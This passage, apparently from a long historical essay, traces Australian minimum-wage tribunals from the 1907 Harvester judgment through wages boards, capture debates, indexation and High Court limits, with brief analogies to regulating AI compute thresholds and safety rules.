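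| Job | McKay's daily rate | Higgins's daily rate | Margin over a labourer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled labourer | 6s | 7s | none |
| Blacksmith's striker | mostly under 6s | 7s 6d | 6d |
| Sheet-iron worker | 8s | 9s | 2s |
| Painter (brush hand) | 6s minimum, mostly 7s | 9s | 2s |
| Carpenter | 9s | 10s | 3s |
| Pattern-maker | 9s | 11s | 4s |

Higgins had firmer evidence for the rates of the different trades. He collected the rates that railways, councils, engineering firms, unions and wages boards had already settled on and looked for agreement among them, rather than trying to work out what a blacksmith needed or how hard it was to drill iron. Most paid fitters, blacksmiths and carpenters about 10s. He also gave weight to agreements that O'Connor had sanctioned in other states. As a check, he compared his results with the ratios between the trades' wages in McKay's factory, on the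 theory that an employer who pays everyone too little may still rank them correctly.

Higgins said he would have attached "overwhelming value" to a wages board's conclusions if experts from both sides had freely reached them. But he declined to follow the board for agricultural implements, McKay's own industry. It had failed to agree on anything for months, then suddenly produced a set of rates on the evenings of 7 and 8 October, as the hearing opened. Its chair had refused to accept any motion for a wage above the average that reputable employers paid.

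The ironmoulders' board was under no such restriction, and Higgins was tempted to defer to it. It had set 8s for light moulding, which included farm machinery, and 9s or 10s for heavy work. But the employers had voted for the distinction and the workers against it, and the chair, who had no experience of the trade, had broken the tie. Higgins found that the big foundries paid the same for both kinds of work, and he set the rate at 10s.

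Higgins set no rate for "improvers" because he could not define the group. McKay's list used the word for 59 grown men, at least one of them 31, who did tradesmen's work for less than a tradesman's wage. In the sheet-iron department a journeyman got 8s a day and an improver 7s 10d, and George McKay admitted that he could see no real difference between the two. Higgins thought some of these men were fully trained and underpaid, while others had learned only one easy part of a trade. He left improvers out of the schedule, so an employer who kept them would have to prove that each one's pay was fair. He softened the change by letting employers pay reduced rates to some half-trained men under 25 for two years.

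The schedule worked more like a regulation than a ruling on one factory. A manufacturer covered by it could get an exemption by showing customs officials that the goods had been made on its terms. The schedule would remain in force "until altered", and McKay, any union in the trades concerned, or a twentieth of the workforce could apply for a change. Taranaki Daily News' *Federal Arbitration Court* (1907), a New Zealand report printed the next day, described the wages as applying throughout the Commonwealth. Strictly, they were only a condition for avoiding a tax, and a manufacturer could lawfully pay lower wages and pay the £6 tax instead.

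### Higgins's protest

Higgins did all this under protest. He complained in the judgment of "the shunting of legislative responsibility" and said parliament might almost as reasonably have told a court to do what was "right" about land, without giving it any laws to apply. He argued that the public trusted judges largely because they carried out decisions elected politicians had already reached in open debate. A judge who had to decide what was fair between employers and workers was making the political decision himself, although voters could not remove him. He would also draw the courts into "the range of political fire".

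The complaint was awkward for Higgins to make because he had spoken in favour of the bill as a member of parliament the year before. Despite objecting to the power, he used it boldly, setting pay for more than twenty kinds of work when he could have ruled on one. But he was right about the risk, since parliament had given him no principle for choosing between 7s and 7s 6d. Higgins pointed out that parliament could amend the Act if it disagreed with his reading, but the challenge came from the employers.

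### The Act falls and the figure survives

McKay neither raised his wages to the new standard nor paid the excise. The government prosecuted him and another Melbourne manufacturer, William Barger, and both argued that the Act was unconstitutional. Victoria intervened on their side. The High Court agreed with them by three votes to two in *R v Barger* in June 1908.

The majority's main ground, according to Dominion's *The New Protection* (1908), a New Zealand newspaper report from the following day, was that the Act was in substance an attempt to regulate wages inside the states, not a tax. The constitution had left the regulation of those wages to the states. The majority added that the Act would be invalid even if it were a tax. Wages under federal awards could vary from place to place, so the exemption would too, and the constitution forbade such discrimination. Deakin had tried to avoid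 much the same difficulty by dropping the wages boards. The constitution also bans "tacking", which means putting other matters into a tax law, and *Responsible government in the Dominions* discusses the Excise Tariff as a famous test of that rule.

The two judges who had run the exemption scheme, O'Connor and Higgins, sat on the case. O'Connor joined the majority that struck the Act down. Higgins dissented with Isaac Isaacs, arguing that the Act obliged nobody to do anything except pay a tax, and that the court should not consider parliament's motives for imposing it.

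The High Court had struck down the law that made the fairness of wages a legal question, without considering whether 7s was fair, so McKay's labourers had no right to the extra shilling. But Higgins was still president of the Arbitration Court and could make awards in interstate disputes, and employers could not escape an award by paying a tax instead. About a year after Harvester he made his first award, for cooks, bakers and butchers on ships. He gave the lowest grade, the scullerymen, the Harvester wage, less a deduction because their employers provided part of their keep.

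In 1909 Higgins refused to go below the Harvester rate, even though the mining company BHP produced evidence that its mine at Broken Hill was becoming uneconomic. He said the living wage must be "a thing sacrosanct, beyond the reach of bargaining". He argued that workers would never stop striking until they had enough to live on, which may be true, but he gave no reason to think that seven shillings was the wage at which they would stop. Hancock is more critical of this than of the original decision. He accepts that Higgins had poor information in 1907 and was under pressure to decide quickly, but objects that Higgins later gave the figure more authority than its origins justified.

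By 1911 Higgins was calling this minimum the "basic wage", to which the Court added margins for skill. Later awards changed the amount as prices rose, but they started from the 7s of 1907. The Fair Work Commission still describes the Harvester decision as the basis of the minimum wage that applies to most Australian workers.

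## How often did the tribunals revise their standards?

Neither the wages boards nor the Arbitration Court started with a timetable for revising wages. A board's rate lasted until the board replaced it, and Higgins's seven shillings lasted until he or a colleague decided it was out of date. Both bodies could act much faster than a parliament, but for long periods they didn't.

### The boards before and after 1907

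Between 1900 and 1906, Victoria's wages boards changed only 4.61 per cent of their minimum rates a year. At that pace, an average rate would have lasted about 22 years. Between 1907 and 1913 they changed 21.7 per cent a year, or each rate about once every four and a half years. The jewellers' board, for example, met in 1900, 1909 and 1912, and left some of its rates unchanged throughout. These figures come from the lists of minimum rates that Victoria's chief factory inspector published each year. Seltzer used them to compile more than 19,000 observations, counting each rate once for every year it appeared. The observations cover more than 1,100 adult occupations, as well as apprentices and improvers.

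Prices were rising slowly, so a rate that stayed the same bought less each year. In any one year, about half of the rates lost value. Over the whole period, the median change in real minimum wages was a rise of only 2.5 per cent. The boards eventually kept up with prices, but a worker's pay could lose value for years before the board next met.

Meetings cost money because members received a daily fee and expenses. Boards were less likely to change a rate they had changed in the previous two years. Politics also affected how active the boards were. They were least active around the time when employers chose the chair, and much busier from 1907, when the economy was also recovering. Seltzer estimates that each extra percentage point of national unemployment reduced the average annual rise in minimum rates, which was about 3 per cent, by 0.8 percentage points.

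Parliament had put people from the trade on each board so that rates would suit that trade. Yet Seltzer finds little sign that boards responded to rising or falling employment in their own trades from one year to the next. Seltzer's main equation explains less than a tenth of the variation in annual changes, so members may still have considered local conditions that the inspector did not record, such as orders or profits.

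The boards certainly watched one another. The first meeting of a board was usually the most contentious. By the middle of the 1900s, meetings were shorter and calmer, unanimous decisions were common, and both sides argued from rates that other boards had already set. Following precedent saved the members from debating what a fair wage was every time they met. It also helped badly paid trades catch up, since the trades whose minimum rates grew fastest after 1901 had mostly started with low ones. The drawback is that mistakes also spread from board to board.

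Higgins's 42s a week became another precedent, although it did not bind the boards. Hammond and a later historian, P. G. Macarthy, both argued that after 1907 the boards concentrated on raising the lowest-paid men to at least 36s, and usually to 42s. Seltzer's figures suggest that the boards did move in this direction, but slowly. A man's minimum rose by about a third of a percentage point more each year for every shilling it was below 42s. A labourer on 36s, who was 6s short, gained roughly an extra 8d a year. Boards were no more likely to change a rate because it was below 42s, but when they did change rates, they gave the lowest-paid men larger increases. By 1906, nearly three-quarters of the men's occupations they covered already had minimums above 42s, so the new figure mattered mainly to the rest.

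### A price index, and a war

Higgins kept his own figure unchanged for almost as long as a slow wages board might have. In 1911 a union of engine drivers asked for a higher rate because prices had risen. He agreed that they had, but said the evidence did not justify an increase. In 1912 he set a minimum of 8s a day for rural workers, though he still had no reliable way to measure the change in prices.

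Late that year the Commonwealth Statistician began publishing an index of food prices, grocery prices and rents. Higgins first used it to calculate a wage in 1913, in a case about gas workers. The index for Melbourne had risen from 922 in 1907 to 1,111, so it took 8s 5¼d to buy what 7s had bought in 1907. He set the basic wage at 8s 6d.

The Court now had a method of revision but didn't have to use it regularly. As Hancock explains, awards usually ran for three to five years, and the basic wage in each stayed the same unless a union could show that living costs had risen substantially. Higgins tended to use average prices for the previous calendar year, while his deputy, Charles Powers, preferred the previous four quarters. Under both methods, wages fell well behind once war and drought pushed prices up.

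In July 1915 Higgins made an award for fertiliser workers. The equivalent of the old 7s in Melbourne was 8s 10d on 1914 prices and 10s 1d on prices for the latest quarter. Higgins had both figures but chose 8s 10d, in an award meant to last three years, because he thought the war and the drought had caused most of the jump. He pointed out that the union could apply for more if prices kept rising. His guess was reasonable, but it turned out wrong, and labourers bore the cost.

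By November 1920 the basic wage in federal awards ranged from 51s to 82s a week and averaged 67s 3d. Each amount was supposed to be the modern equivalent of Higgins's 42s. The differences depended largely on when the Court had last dealt with each union.

Employers argued that the index overstated the rise in living costs, since a family could switch to cheaper food. Higgins addressed this argument in a 1916 meat industry case, where he learned that one company had opened a stall to sell ox cheek, which nobody had bought before the war. He said that for people on the basic wage, switching to cheaper food generally meant a worse diet. He was willing to reconsider if employers could show that a complete diet was cheaper and as nourishing, but he would not decide between rival theories of what people should eat.

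### The Piddington Commission

Both judges had been asking for a proper inquiry into living costs. The prime minister, W. M. Hughes, promised one before the 1919 election, partly because he thought low real wages were causing strikes. His Royal Commission on the Basic Wage resembled a national wages board. It had three members from each side, who agreed on a barrister, A. B. Piddington, as chair. Hughes's government told the commission to find the cost of "reasonable standards of comfort" for a man, his wife and three children under fourteen.

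The commission heard nearly 800 witnesses, whereas Higgins had heard about the spending of eleven households. It wrote a list of necessities and priced them, rather than inferring needs from what families spent. The list included a five-room house with a bath, and enough food to give a working man 3,500 calories a day. The commission took 5 per cent off the clothing budget because a housewife could cut down old garments, and allowed nothing for alcohol, church or charity.

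In November 1920 the members agreed unanimously that this standard cost about £5 16s (116s) a week in Melbourne. The unions had claimed well over 200s. Even if fully adjusted for prices, Higgins's 42s would have been only about 93s, a fifth too low for the family it was meant to support.

The day after Hughes received the report, the Commonwealth Statistician, George Knibbs, advised him that the country could not pay such a wage. That afternoon Hughes also asked Piddington for his opinion. Piddington replied the same night that the increase would cost £93 million a year, or 31 per cent of national production, and would ruin manufacturers who sold abroad. Piddington had left services out of his production figure, so the percentage was too high. But Knibbs calculated that even if manufacturers gave all their interest and profit to their workers, they could pay no more than 113s 10d.

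Piddington also saw that the bill was so large because paying every man enough for a wife and three children meant supporting 450,000 wives and 2.1 million children who did not exist. He proposed lowering the basic wage to what a couple needed and paying an allowance for each child from a tax on employers. A man with three children would still get 116s, but the average cost to employers would be 90s a worker. Hughes introduced a smaller version, but only for federal public servants. There was no national child allowance until 1941.

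The unions asked the Arbitration Court to adopt the 116s instead. Higgins refused in May 1921, shortly before he left the Court, saying that the commission's instructions had not mentioned a basic wage or an unskilled worker. Hancock calls this "casuistry", which seems fair, since everyone involved knew why Hughes had appointed the commission. The economic objection was much stronger. Unemployment was rising, and Hancock thinks an increase of about 40 per cent would have badly damaged the economy, the arbitration system or both.

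### Automatic adjustment

The Court did adopt one of the commission's recommendations, to adjust wages every quarter. It did so just as prices began to fall, so quick revision helped employers, and unions wanted the Court to use older prices. In a gas workers' case in October 1921, the union asked for 90s 6d a week, based on prices in the year to June. Using prices for the year to September gave 84s 6d, and using the September quarter alone gave 79s 6d. The Court's choice of months could therefore change the weekly wage by 11s, even with the same index.

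Powers first ordered quarterly adjustments based on the previous twelve months, then switched in December to the latest quarter alone. He also added 3s a week, because any wage based on last quarter's prices would be slightly out of date whenever prices were rising. The full Court approved the method in October 1922. Each award now contained a table showing the wage that went with each range of the index, and the rule behind it was roughly this:

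weekly basic wage = 42s × (last quarter's index ÷ 1907 index), to the nearest shilling, plus 3s

Melbourne's prices in 1915 illustrate the method, although the Court was not yet using it to adjust wages. Food, groceries and rent that had cost 17s 6d in 1907 cost 22s 11d in the first quarter of 1915 and 25s 3d in the second.

- Using the first quarter, 42s × (22s 11d ÷ 17s 6d) = 55s. Adding 3s gives 58s.
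- Using the second quarter, 42s × (25s 3d ÷ 17s 6d) = 60s 7d, which rounds to 61s. Adding 3s gives 64s.

A labourer's pay would have gone up by 6s at the start of August without a hearing. Under Higgins's actual award that July, the labourer got 53s.

### The Court abandons the formula

Quarterly adjustment lasted three decades, but it did not protect workers in the Depression. As prices fell, the tables reduced money wages, as designed. In January 1931 the Court cut wages under its awards by a further 10 per cent. Export prices had collapsed and overseas lending had stopped, and the judges decided that the country could no longer afford the existing real wage. Higgins had insisted that the basic wage must not be reduced at all because of hard times. The Court now put the economy's capacity to pay ahead of that principle, and did not remove the cut until 1934.

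In 1953, after a burst of inflation, the Court ended automatic adjustment. It reasoned that industry could not necessarily afford to raise wages in line with prices. Workers then had to wait for the Court to hear and decide a case, or, after 1956, for the commission that replaced it to do so. In 1967 the commission abolished the separate basic wage and margins and began setting a single "total wage" for each job. It returned to a form of indexation in 1975 and abandoned it in 1981.

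### Changing a number and changing its premise

For most of these years the Court revised its standard by repeating the same calculation with new prices. It was much slower to ask whether this was the right calculation. The index could show how much 7s in 1907 was worth in 1922, but not whether 7s had been enough in 1907, so every adjustment carried that uncertainty forward. The same could happen with a compute threshold, a legal trigger set at a stated number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. A regulator might raise the threshold every year without asking whether computation is still a good guide to danger.

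The Court had plenty of chances to reconsider the 1907 standard. In 1914 Justice Heydon of the New South Wales court rejected Higgins's family of "about five", because census figures showed an average of fewer than two dependent children. Higgins answered in 1916 with a figure of 2.24 for poorer families, and joked that a court that fed a quarter of a child might as well feed the other three-quarters. This didn't explain why a bachelor's employer should pay for three children. Powers collected enough evidence in 1918 to start again, but felt that a deputy president should not do so alone. After 1923 the Court's own rules required single judges to keep to the 1907 starting point unless the full Court changed it. Hancock suggests that the Court could at least have kept the amount and admitted that it supported a smaller family.

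The tribunals held even longer to the assumption that men supported families and women did not. In 1912 Higgins gave women who picked fruit the same shilling an hour as men, so that employers would not replace the men with women on lower pay. But he regarded packing fruit as women's work and set 9d an hour for it, 75 per cent of the men's rate, without investigating what the women needed. In 1919 he set a minimum of 35s a week for women in the clothing trades and 65s for men. He had allowed a woman 22s for lodging and 12s 6d for clothes, which left 6d a week for everything else.

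That was 54 per cent of the men's rate, and it remained the usual proportion until the Second World War. Seltzer dates the 54 per cent to 1912, but the judgments Hancock quotes point to 1919. The Court raised the proportion to 75 per cent in 1950. Its successor ordered equal pay for women doing the same work as men in 1969, and for work of equal value in 1972, but did not extend the adult minimum wage to women until 1974. Women's wages rose from 71 per cent of men's in 1968 to 93 per cent in 1978. The tribunal had the power to make a large change quickly, but took half a century to decide to use it.

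### The annual review

The Fair Work Act 2009 now requires the Fair Work Commission to review minimum wages every financial year, but leaves the amount to the Commission. According to the Fair Work Ombudsman's *Minimum wages fact sheet*, an expert panel considers written submissions, holds consultations and commissions research. The panel must weigh factors including the state of the economy, gender equality and the needs of the low paid, but the Act gives no formula for combining them.

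The Fair Work Commission's *Annual Wage Review 2026*, which a panel of seven issued on 2 June 2026, raised minimum award rates by 4.75 per cent from 1 July. These rates set the pay of almost 2.8 million people, about one employee in five. The separate national minimum wage, which applies to very few workers, rose from $24.95 to $26.44 an hour.

An annual review doesn't guarantee that wages keep up with prices. Most workers on award rates were still earning less in real terms than in July 2021. Closing the gap would have taken a rise of well over 5 per cent, which the panel decided against because inflation was high and a war in the Middle East had disrupted oil supplies. Rishworth (2026), in *Award and minimum wage workers to receive at least 4.75% pay increase*, speaking as employment minister, called the result "a real wage increase". It probably was for the lowest paid, who got about 6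 per cent, but the 4.75 per cent that the others got was almost exactly the inflation forecast for the year to June. The panel said only that workers would generally be no worse off than in July 2025. Unlike in 1915, it looked at current prices, said openly that it was leaving a gap, and has to look again within a year.

The Fair Work Commission handles deeper questions separately and more slowly. It is phasing out the lowest pay grade for permanent jobs in three stages, which will affect about 100,000 people. In 2024, more than fifty years after its predecessor ordered equal pay for work of equal value, it began reviewing whether awards undervalue work done mainly by women. It has finished with the first group, which includes childcare workers, dental assistants and pharmacists, whose pay will rise over the next few years. It plans to hear cases about nurses and flight attendants next.

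## Whose interests did the wage tribunals serve, and who overruled them?

People have complained that tribunals undervalue women's work for as long as there have been wages boards. Mary Rankin, the British scholar who had watched the boards at work, argued in 1916 that well-organised groups had turned a law against sweated labour to their own advantage. The historian Jenny Lee made the argument more sharply in 1987. Both thought the boards mainly served unions of skilled men and employers who already paid good wages, because those groups were best represented on them. Seltzer set out to test this view.

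### Skilled men and large brewers

Lee found that nearly all the workers' representatives who pushed for higher minimums were adult men chosen by the unions. They talked about equity, but she thought "their clear intention was to exclude women". A high minimum can have that effect, because employers who hire women for their low wages have less reason to do so once the law raises those wages. Seltzer and Borland found this motive in the records of the boot, jam and pastry boards. Men typically asked for higher pay for themselves, and they also wanted women's and children's pay to move closer to theirs, which would reduce competition for their jobs.

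In the furniture trade the competitors were Chinese workers, who typically worked longer hours than white workers for much less money. According to Lee, the workers' side of the Furniture Board hoped that minimum wages and standard hours would "drive the Chinese out of the trade". This may not have worked. Factory inspectors usually reported that employers obeyed the determinations, except in trades where most workers were Chinese.

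Some employers wanted a high minimum too. In September 1900 the Maltsters Association wrote to the Brewers' Board on behalf of large firms such as Carlton, Castlemaine and Fosters, which supported a minimum above the going rate. The association complained that the trade paid sweating wages, which was "manifestly unfair to the Employer that will not descend to the depth" of his competitors. A higher minimum would cost the large brewers little if they already paid it, and would raise costs for firms that paid less.

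The letter is good evidence of what the large brewers wanted, but it doesn't prove the rule was bad. The anti-sweating reformers had made the same argument about undercutting, and the cheaper firms' labourers would also gain from a higher rate if they kept their jobs. The large brewers also didn't get everything they wanted. Two years later, Fosters complained about having to overpay its bottle cleaners.

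Rankin thought that after 1900, when parliament opened the system to all factory trades, most boards set rates primarily for skilled men. Adult men made up 27 per cent of the workers under the boards in 1900 and 51 per cent by 1913, but most of that change came from adding boards in trades that employed few women. The share of women and girls among all covered workers fell from 58 to 32 per cent over the same years, but they still made up 51 per cent of workers in the six original trades in 1913.

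### Who gained from the changes in rates?

To test the charge of capture, Seltzer compared about 6,800 year-to-year changes in individual minimum rates, allowing for the board, the year, how recently the board had changed the rate, and whether employment in the trade was growing. If the boards were protecting the weak, the fastest increases should have gone to low rates and to women and young people, but if skilled men had captured the boards, they should have gone to high rates and to adult men.

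The results support parts of both accounts. For every extra shilling on a minimum rate, the next year's rise was about 0.13 percentage points smaller. A minimum 10s a week lower than another would therefore be expected to grow about 1.3 percentage points a year faster, which is hard to explain if the best-paid men were running the boards for themselves. But adult men did better than everyone else. When men's and women's minimums started at the same rate, the men's rose about 2 percentage points a year faster. In a typical year the boards raised 19 per cent of the rates for men, 14 per cent of those for women and 12 per cent of those for apprentices and improvers.

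Shirt-making was an extreme case. Until 1912 its board set a single minimum for all adults, then 20s a week. That year it introduced separate rates by sex and occupation, and the lowest rate for men rose from 20s to 60s. Women's rates became 22s 5d, 30s, 35s or 50s, depending on the job. The practical effect was smaller, because only 53 of the trade's 1,483 adult workers were men and most of them already earned well over 20s. Women's average pay rose by only 1s 6d that year, so few of them can have been getting the higher rates.

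The men's advantage of 2 points a year is for men and women who started on the same rate. Most women started much lower, and low rates rose faster, which offset some of that advantage. Seltzer also estimated growth from 1901 to 1913 for jobs that had a minimum by 1901. He found that adult men's real minimums grew only 0.3 percentage points more than women's over the twelve years if every rate counts equally, but about 9 points more if rates that covered more workers count for more. So men probably gained on women, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the method.

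Men earned far more than women everywhere, so Seltzer examined what would have happened without boards by comparing the six original trades with 23 trades that had none. Until 1904 women's pay as a share of men's followed much the same path in both groups. After that, men in the trades with boards pulled ahead. He concludes that the boards may have made the gap between men's and women's pay slightly wider than it would have been in an unregulated market, and the evidence doesn't seem to support a stronger claim.

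This is a different kind of capture from the one Lee described. Men who wanted to price women out of a trade would have pushed women's minimums up faster than their own, but the boards raised men's minimums faster. However, some evidence suggests that pricing women out would have helped men. In one of Seltzer and Borland's estimates, a 10 per cent rise in the women's minimum was associated with about 3 per cent more jobs for men. The estimate is less certain under their other methods, and they found no clear effect of the women's minimum on women's employment.

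### Expertise or capture?

Pricing people out of work is the most serious harm a captured board could do. To measure the effect on jobs, Seltzer and Borland first compared changes in minimum rates with changes in employment, trade by trade. A 10 per cent rise in the minimum went with a fall of about 2 per cent in the number of adult men employed. But if boards waited for good times to raise wages, growing demand could have hidden some of the job losses.

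Seltzer and Borland used the Harvester judgment to get around this problem. Higgins had chosen 42s without considering how Victorian trades such as brickmaking were doing, yet the boards began to raise their lowest rates towards it. The gap between a trade's minimum and 42s therefore predicts part of the later increases, for reasons unrelated to that trade's prospects. Using only that part of the increases, they got a similar estimate of job losses, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The published version of the study, *The Impact of the 1896 Factory and Shops Act* (Seltzer and Borland 2018), calls the effects on employment "modest, at best".

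The study acknowledges that its explanation, that insiders on the boards kept rates close to the market, can't be the whole story. Increases copied from Higgins's figure did not reflect the members' knowledge of their trade, so they should have led to more job losses, but the study found no clear sign that they did.

Even if the explanation is right, it does not settle whether the boards were expert or captured. Suppose most firms in a trade pay 42s and the board sets a minimum of 40s. A defender would say the board's members knew what the trade could afford, and helped the worst-paid workers without putting them out of a job. A critic would say the established firms had to change nothing while their cheapest competitors had to pay more, and the union's members were safer from being undercut. Both descriptions fit the 40s minimum and the unanimous votes that became common on the boards, since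 every member could be content with the result.

The boards are better judged by how they treated people who were not represented on them. Women's slower progress counts against the boards on that test. A similar test would apply to a board that turned the existing practices of leading AI companies into binding rules, because the companies' approval would be very weak evidence that the rules protected anyone else.

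### Who chose the chair

The boards' own rules also affected who won. Employers had a veto from about 1902 to 1905 because they had the power to pick the chair. Between 1903 and 1906 fewer than 5 per cent of existing minimum rates went up, and the government created only nine new boards, compared with 28 in the two years before. The boards for woodworkers and for fellmongers, who removed wool from sheepskins, cut most of their rates in 1903 and 1904.

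The lull had several possible causes besides the loss of the neutral chair. William Irvine's government also made new boards harder to set up in 1903, the "reputable employers" rule dates from the same year, and many boards had only just set their first rates. Parliament restored the neutral chair in 1905, but the boards did not become much busier until 1907, when the "reputable employers" rule was also removed. The veto probably held wages down, though nobody can say how much of the lull it explains. When the boards became active again, adult men benefited more than women.

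### McKay leaves Ballarat

An employer could also move out of a board's reach. Hugh McKay, whose application led to the Harvester judgment, originally built his machines in Ballarat. After a board's determination affected his foundry, he temporarily shut the works, then reopened everything except the foundry. According to *The Closed Iron Foundry*, a newspaper report from the time, he meant to keep it closed until the determination was no longer in force, and threatened to leave Ballarat if there was any more interference.

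Five hundred of McKay's employees signed a petition asking the minister to suspend the determination until a new tariff let local harvesters compete with foreign ones on equal terms. The minister thought only an appeal to the Industrial Court could suspend it. The signatures are weak evidence of what the workers thought of the board, since McKay had just shown he was willing to close part of the factory.

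In 1904 McKay bought a disused implement works at Braybrook, on the western edge of Melbourne, and in 1906 he began moving the rest of his business there. According to Museums Victoria, he moved because he was paying high rail charges to bring fuel and materials to Ballarat and send harvesters back to the coast, because he wanted room to expand, and because Braybrook was in a shire, where the Factories Act and its boards did not apply. The Old Treasury Building, a museum in Melbourne, says he had two aims, to avoid the boards and to reduce transport costs. The freight savings alone might have justified the move.

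eMelbourne's *Sunshine Harvester Works* notes that McKay's new site at Braybrook kept the wages boards away only "for a time", and the Excise Tariff Act applied nationwide. By October 1907 McKay was defending his Braybrook wages before Higgins, who had far more freedom to set a high rate than the boards had had under the "reputable employers" rule.

### The "industrial relations club"

Later critics brought a similar charge against the federal system. In 1983 Gerard Henderson, a public servant in the federal industrial relations department, published "The Industrial Relations Club" in the conservative magazine *Quadrant*. The Conversation's *The enduring myth of the industrial relations club* quotes his description of a "club-like atmosphere" in which the "high priests" sat on the Conciliation and Arbitration Commission, the successor to the Arbitration Court. The club's other members were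 the ACTU, the main employers' confederation and Henderson's own department. Kelly (2016) quotes him as saying they had "a vested interest in the perpetuation of the system". He thought they made deals to keep the peace and put economic realities second. In a 2013 update he added that the system looked after people in work and neglected those without it.

The article helped to turn conservative politicians against arbitration. Henderson became chief of staff to John Howard, who was then leader of the opposition. In 1986 a group of activists founded the H. R. Nicholls Society to deal with what they called "our Higgins problem". The Society was named after Henry Nicholls, a Tasmanian newspaper editor who was charged with contempt of court in 1911 for calling Higgins a "political judge" (Bongiorno 2015, *The anti–industrial relations club*). Higgins had warned in 1907 that deciding what wages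 were fair would expose judges to this kind of attack.

The Conversation's article rejects the idea of a club because at least sixteen members of the Fair Work Commission had worked for employers' organisations or been partners in law firms that acted mainly for employers. That answers the claim that the members knew nothing about business. It doesn't answer Henderson's original charge, which counted the employers' confederation as part of the club in 1983. The fall in the tribunals' reach is a better reply. Awards determined pay and conditions for around 85 per cent of employees in 1983, but by 2012 only 16 per cent relied on them alone.

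The supposed members of the club also fought each other. In 1991 the federal commission at first refused to introduce bargaining at individual workplaces, because it doubted that employers and unions were mature enough for it. According to Dabscheck's *The Contract Regulation Club*, the commission's fiercest critic was Bill Kelty, the head of the ACTU. The next year a Labor government passed a law requiring the commission to approve workplace agreements between unions and employers. A club that existed to protect its own position would hardly have treated the commission, its leading member, this way.

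Dabscheck thinks the critics formed a club of their own, made up of large employers, conservative politicians, think tanks and sympathetic journalists. He argues that they called for deregulation while demanding more rules that favoured employers. His article is a polemic, as Henderson's was, but the length of the Howard government's major industrial law of 2005, 762 pages, gives some support to his claim that the critics wanted more rules.

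Ian Ayres, an American legal scholar, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, proposed a more general defence against capture in a 1991 article on "tripartism". They wanted to include a public interest group, such as a union in workplace safety, in the dealings between a regulator and an industry. The group would see the same information as the regulator, take part in negotiations and have the power to prosecute if the regulator would not. A company would then have to win over the group as well as the regulator. Other groups could compete for its place, which would make it harder to win over.

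The wages boards had some of this protection, since employers could challenge an inflated wage claim and unions could report employers who underpaid. But the two sides checked each other only where their interests conflicted. Union men and high-wage employers disagreed about how much a man should earn, but both could gain from a rule that hurt low-wage competitors. The Chinese furniture makers, most women and the workers employed by those competitors had nobody on the boards to object for them. The public members whom Churchill added to the British boards might have spoken for them, depending on whom the government chose.

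### The High Court sets limits

In the 1904 Act, Parliament tried to make the Arbitration Court's awards final by barring other courts from reviewing them on any ground. The High Court, which had already struck down the law behind the Harvester case in 1908, reviewed them anyway.

The first important test came from the mining company BHP. A two-year agreement had raised the lowest pay at its Broken Hill mine from 7s 6d to 8s 7½d a shift. When the agreement expired at the end of 1908, the company wanted to return to the old rates and the workers refused. About 4,000 people stopped work at the mine and the company's smelters in Port Pirie. In March 1909 Higgins ordered BHP to keep paying the higher wages. Six weeks later the High Court removed the parts of his award that limited contract work and set hours and overtime at Port Pirie, because those matters were not part of the dispute the two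 sides had brought to him.

The High Court left in place the wage rate that Higgins had ordered, but the miners gained little because a tribunal could not make a company employ them. BHP had closed the mine in January and did not reopen it for about two years, so nobody there earned that rate.

The High Court did more damage in 1910, when it struck down a law that let the Arbitration Court extend an award to every employer in an industry, as a *common rule*. In a case about bootmakers, it held that the federal power covered only the settlement of disputes, so an award could not bind employers outside the dispute. Those employers could therefore still undercut the ones bound by the award. Unions responded by sending the same demands to as many employers as they could find, so that each refusal created a dispute. Parliament also tried to stop the High Court from reviewing awards, but in 1914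 the judges ruled that the constitution gave them a power of review that parliament could not remove. In 1911 and 1913, voters rejected proposals to widen the federal industrial power.

In the Boilermakers' case of 1956, the High Court held by four votes to three that a body whose main work was making awards could not also exercise the judicial power of the Commonwealth. The Arbitration Court had fined the Boilermakers' Society, a union, for disobeying its orders during a dispute. Making an award creates new rights, but punishing a breach enforces existing ones, which the constitution allows only true courts to do. Parliament then split the Arbitration Court's work between a new commission, which made awards, and a separate industrial court, which enforced them. The principle still applies, so if Australia set up a federal body to write safety rules for AI developers, a court would have to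 decide whether a developer had broken them and impose any penalty.

### Governments go around the tribunal

Governments had simpler ways to get a different result. In 1920 W. M. Hughes, the prime minister who had appointed the Piddington Commission, passed a law that let his government create special tribunals for particular disputes. Each had a chair and equal numbers from the two sides, much like a wages board, and the government soon used one for the coal industry. Higgins believed that a permanent court had to keep wages consistent between industries, while a tribunal set up to end one strike would concede whatever ended it. A union that expected the Court to refuse its claim would hold out for a special tribunal. Higgins announced his resignation in September 1920 and left the following year.

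Higgins's fear was reasonable, since the government could now choose a new decision-maker whenever a strike became inconvenient. But Hughes had a point too, because the Court could be slow and an elected government facing a coal shortage could not easily tell voters to wait for a hearing.

In 1929 another prime minister, Stanley Bruce, proposed to leave arbitration to the states, except in shipping and on the waterfront. Federal and state tribunals often covered the same workplace with different rules, and in 1926 voters had refused to give the federal parliament fuller control. Hughes, by then a rebel in Bruce's own party, moved that the law should not take effect until the public had voted on it, and the motion passed by one vote. Bruce called an election, which Labor won easily, and he lost his own seat to a trade union official.

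Howard, who became prime minister in 1996, went about it more gradually. His government first cut the subjects that awards could cover to twenty. In 2005, once it controlled both houses of parliament, it passed the Work Choices law, which moved minimum wages from the industrial commission to a new body, the Australian Fair Pay Commission. The old commission survived, but Dabscheck describes moving its functions elsewhere as a "slow and agonising" death. The government rested the law mainly on its constitutional power over corporations, which let it regulate most private employers without waiting for an interstate dispute. Several states challenged the law, and the High Court upheld it in 2006 by five votes to two.

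The government spent $55 million advertising Work Choices, but it remained unpopular. Unions campaigned hard against it, and Howard lost both the 2007 election and his own seat. Bruce is the only other sitting Australian prime minister to have lost his seat. Arbitration was only part of the reason for each defeat, since Bruce also faced a weakening economy and Howard had been in office for more than eleven years.

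Labor's Fair Work Act of 2009 returned minimum wages to an industrial tribunal, now called the Fair Work Commission. The Fair Pay Commission, in its last decision in July 2009, had frozen the minimum wage because of the global financial crisis. The new tribunal raised it by $26 a week the following year. But Labor kept both workplace bargaining at the centre of the system and Howard's use of the corporations power, which gave the federal parliament much of the control over wages that voters had refused it in 1911, 1913 and 1926.

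## What happened when a tribunal was asked to set safety rules?

The Victorian Act of 1896 let boards set wages but not safety rules, many of which Parliament wrote into the Act itself. Nobody could sleep in a room connected to a factory unless a solid wall separated the two from floor to ceiling. Shopkeepers had to provide one seat for every three assistants and let them sit down at reasonable times. Anyone in charge of a factory's steam boiler needed a certificate from a board of examiners.

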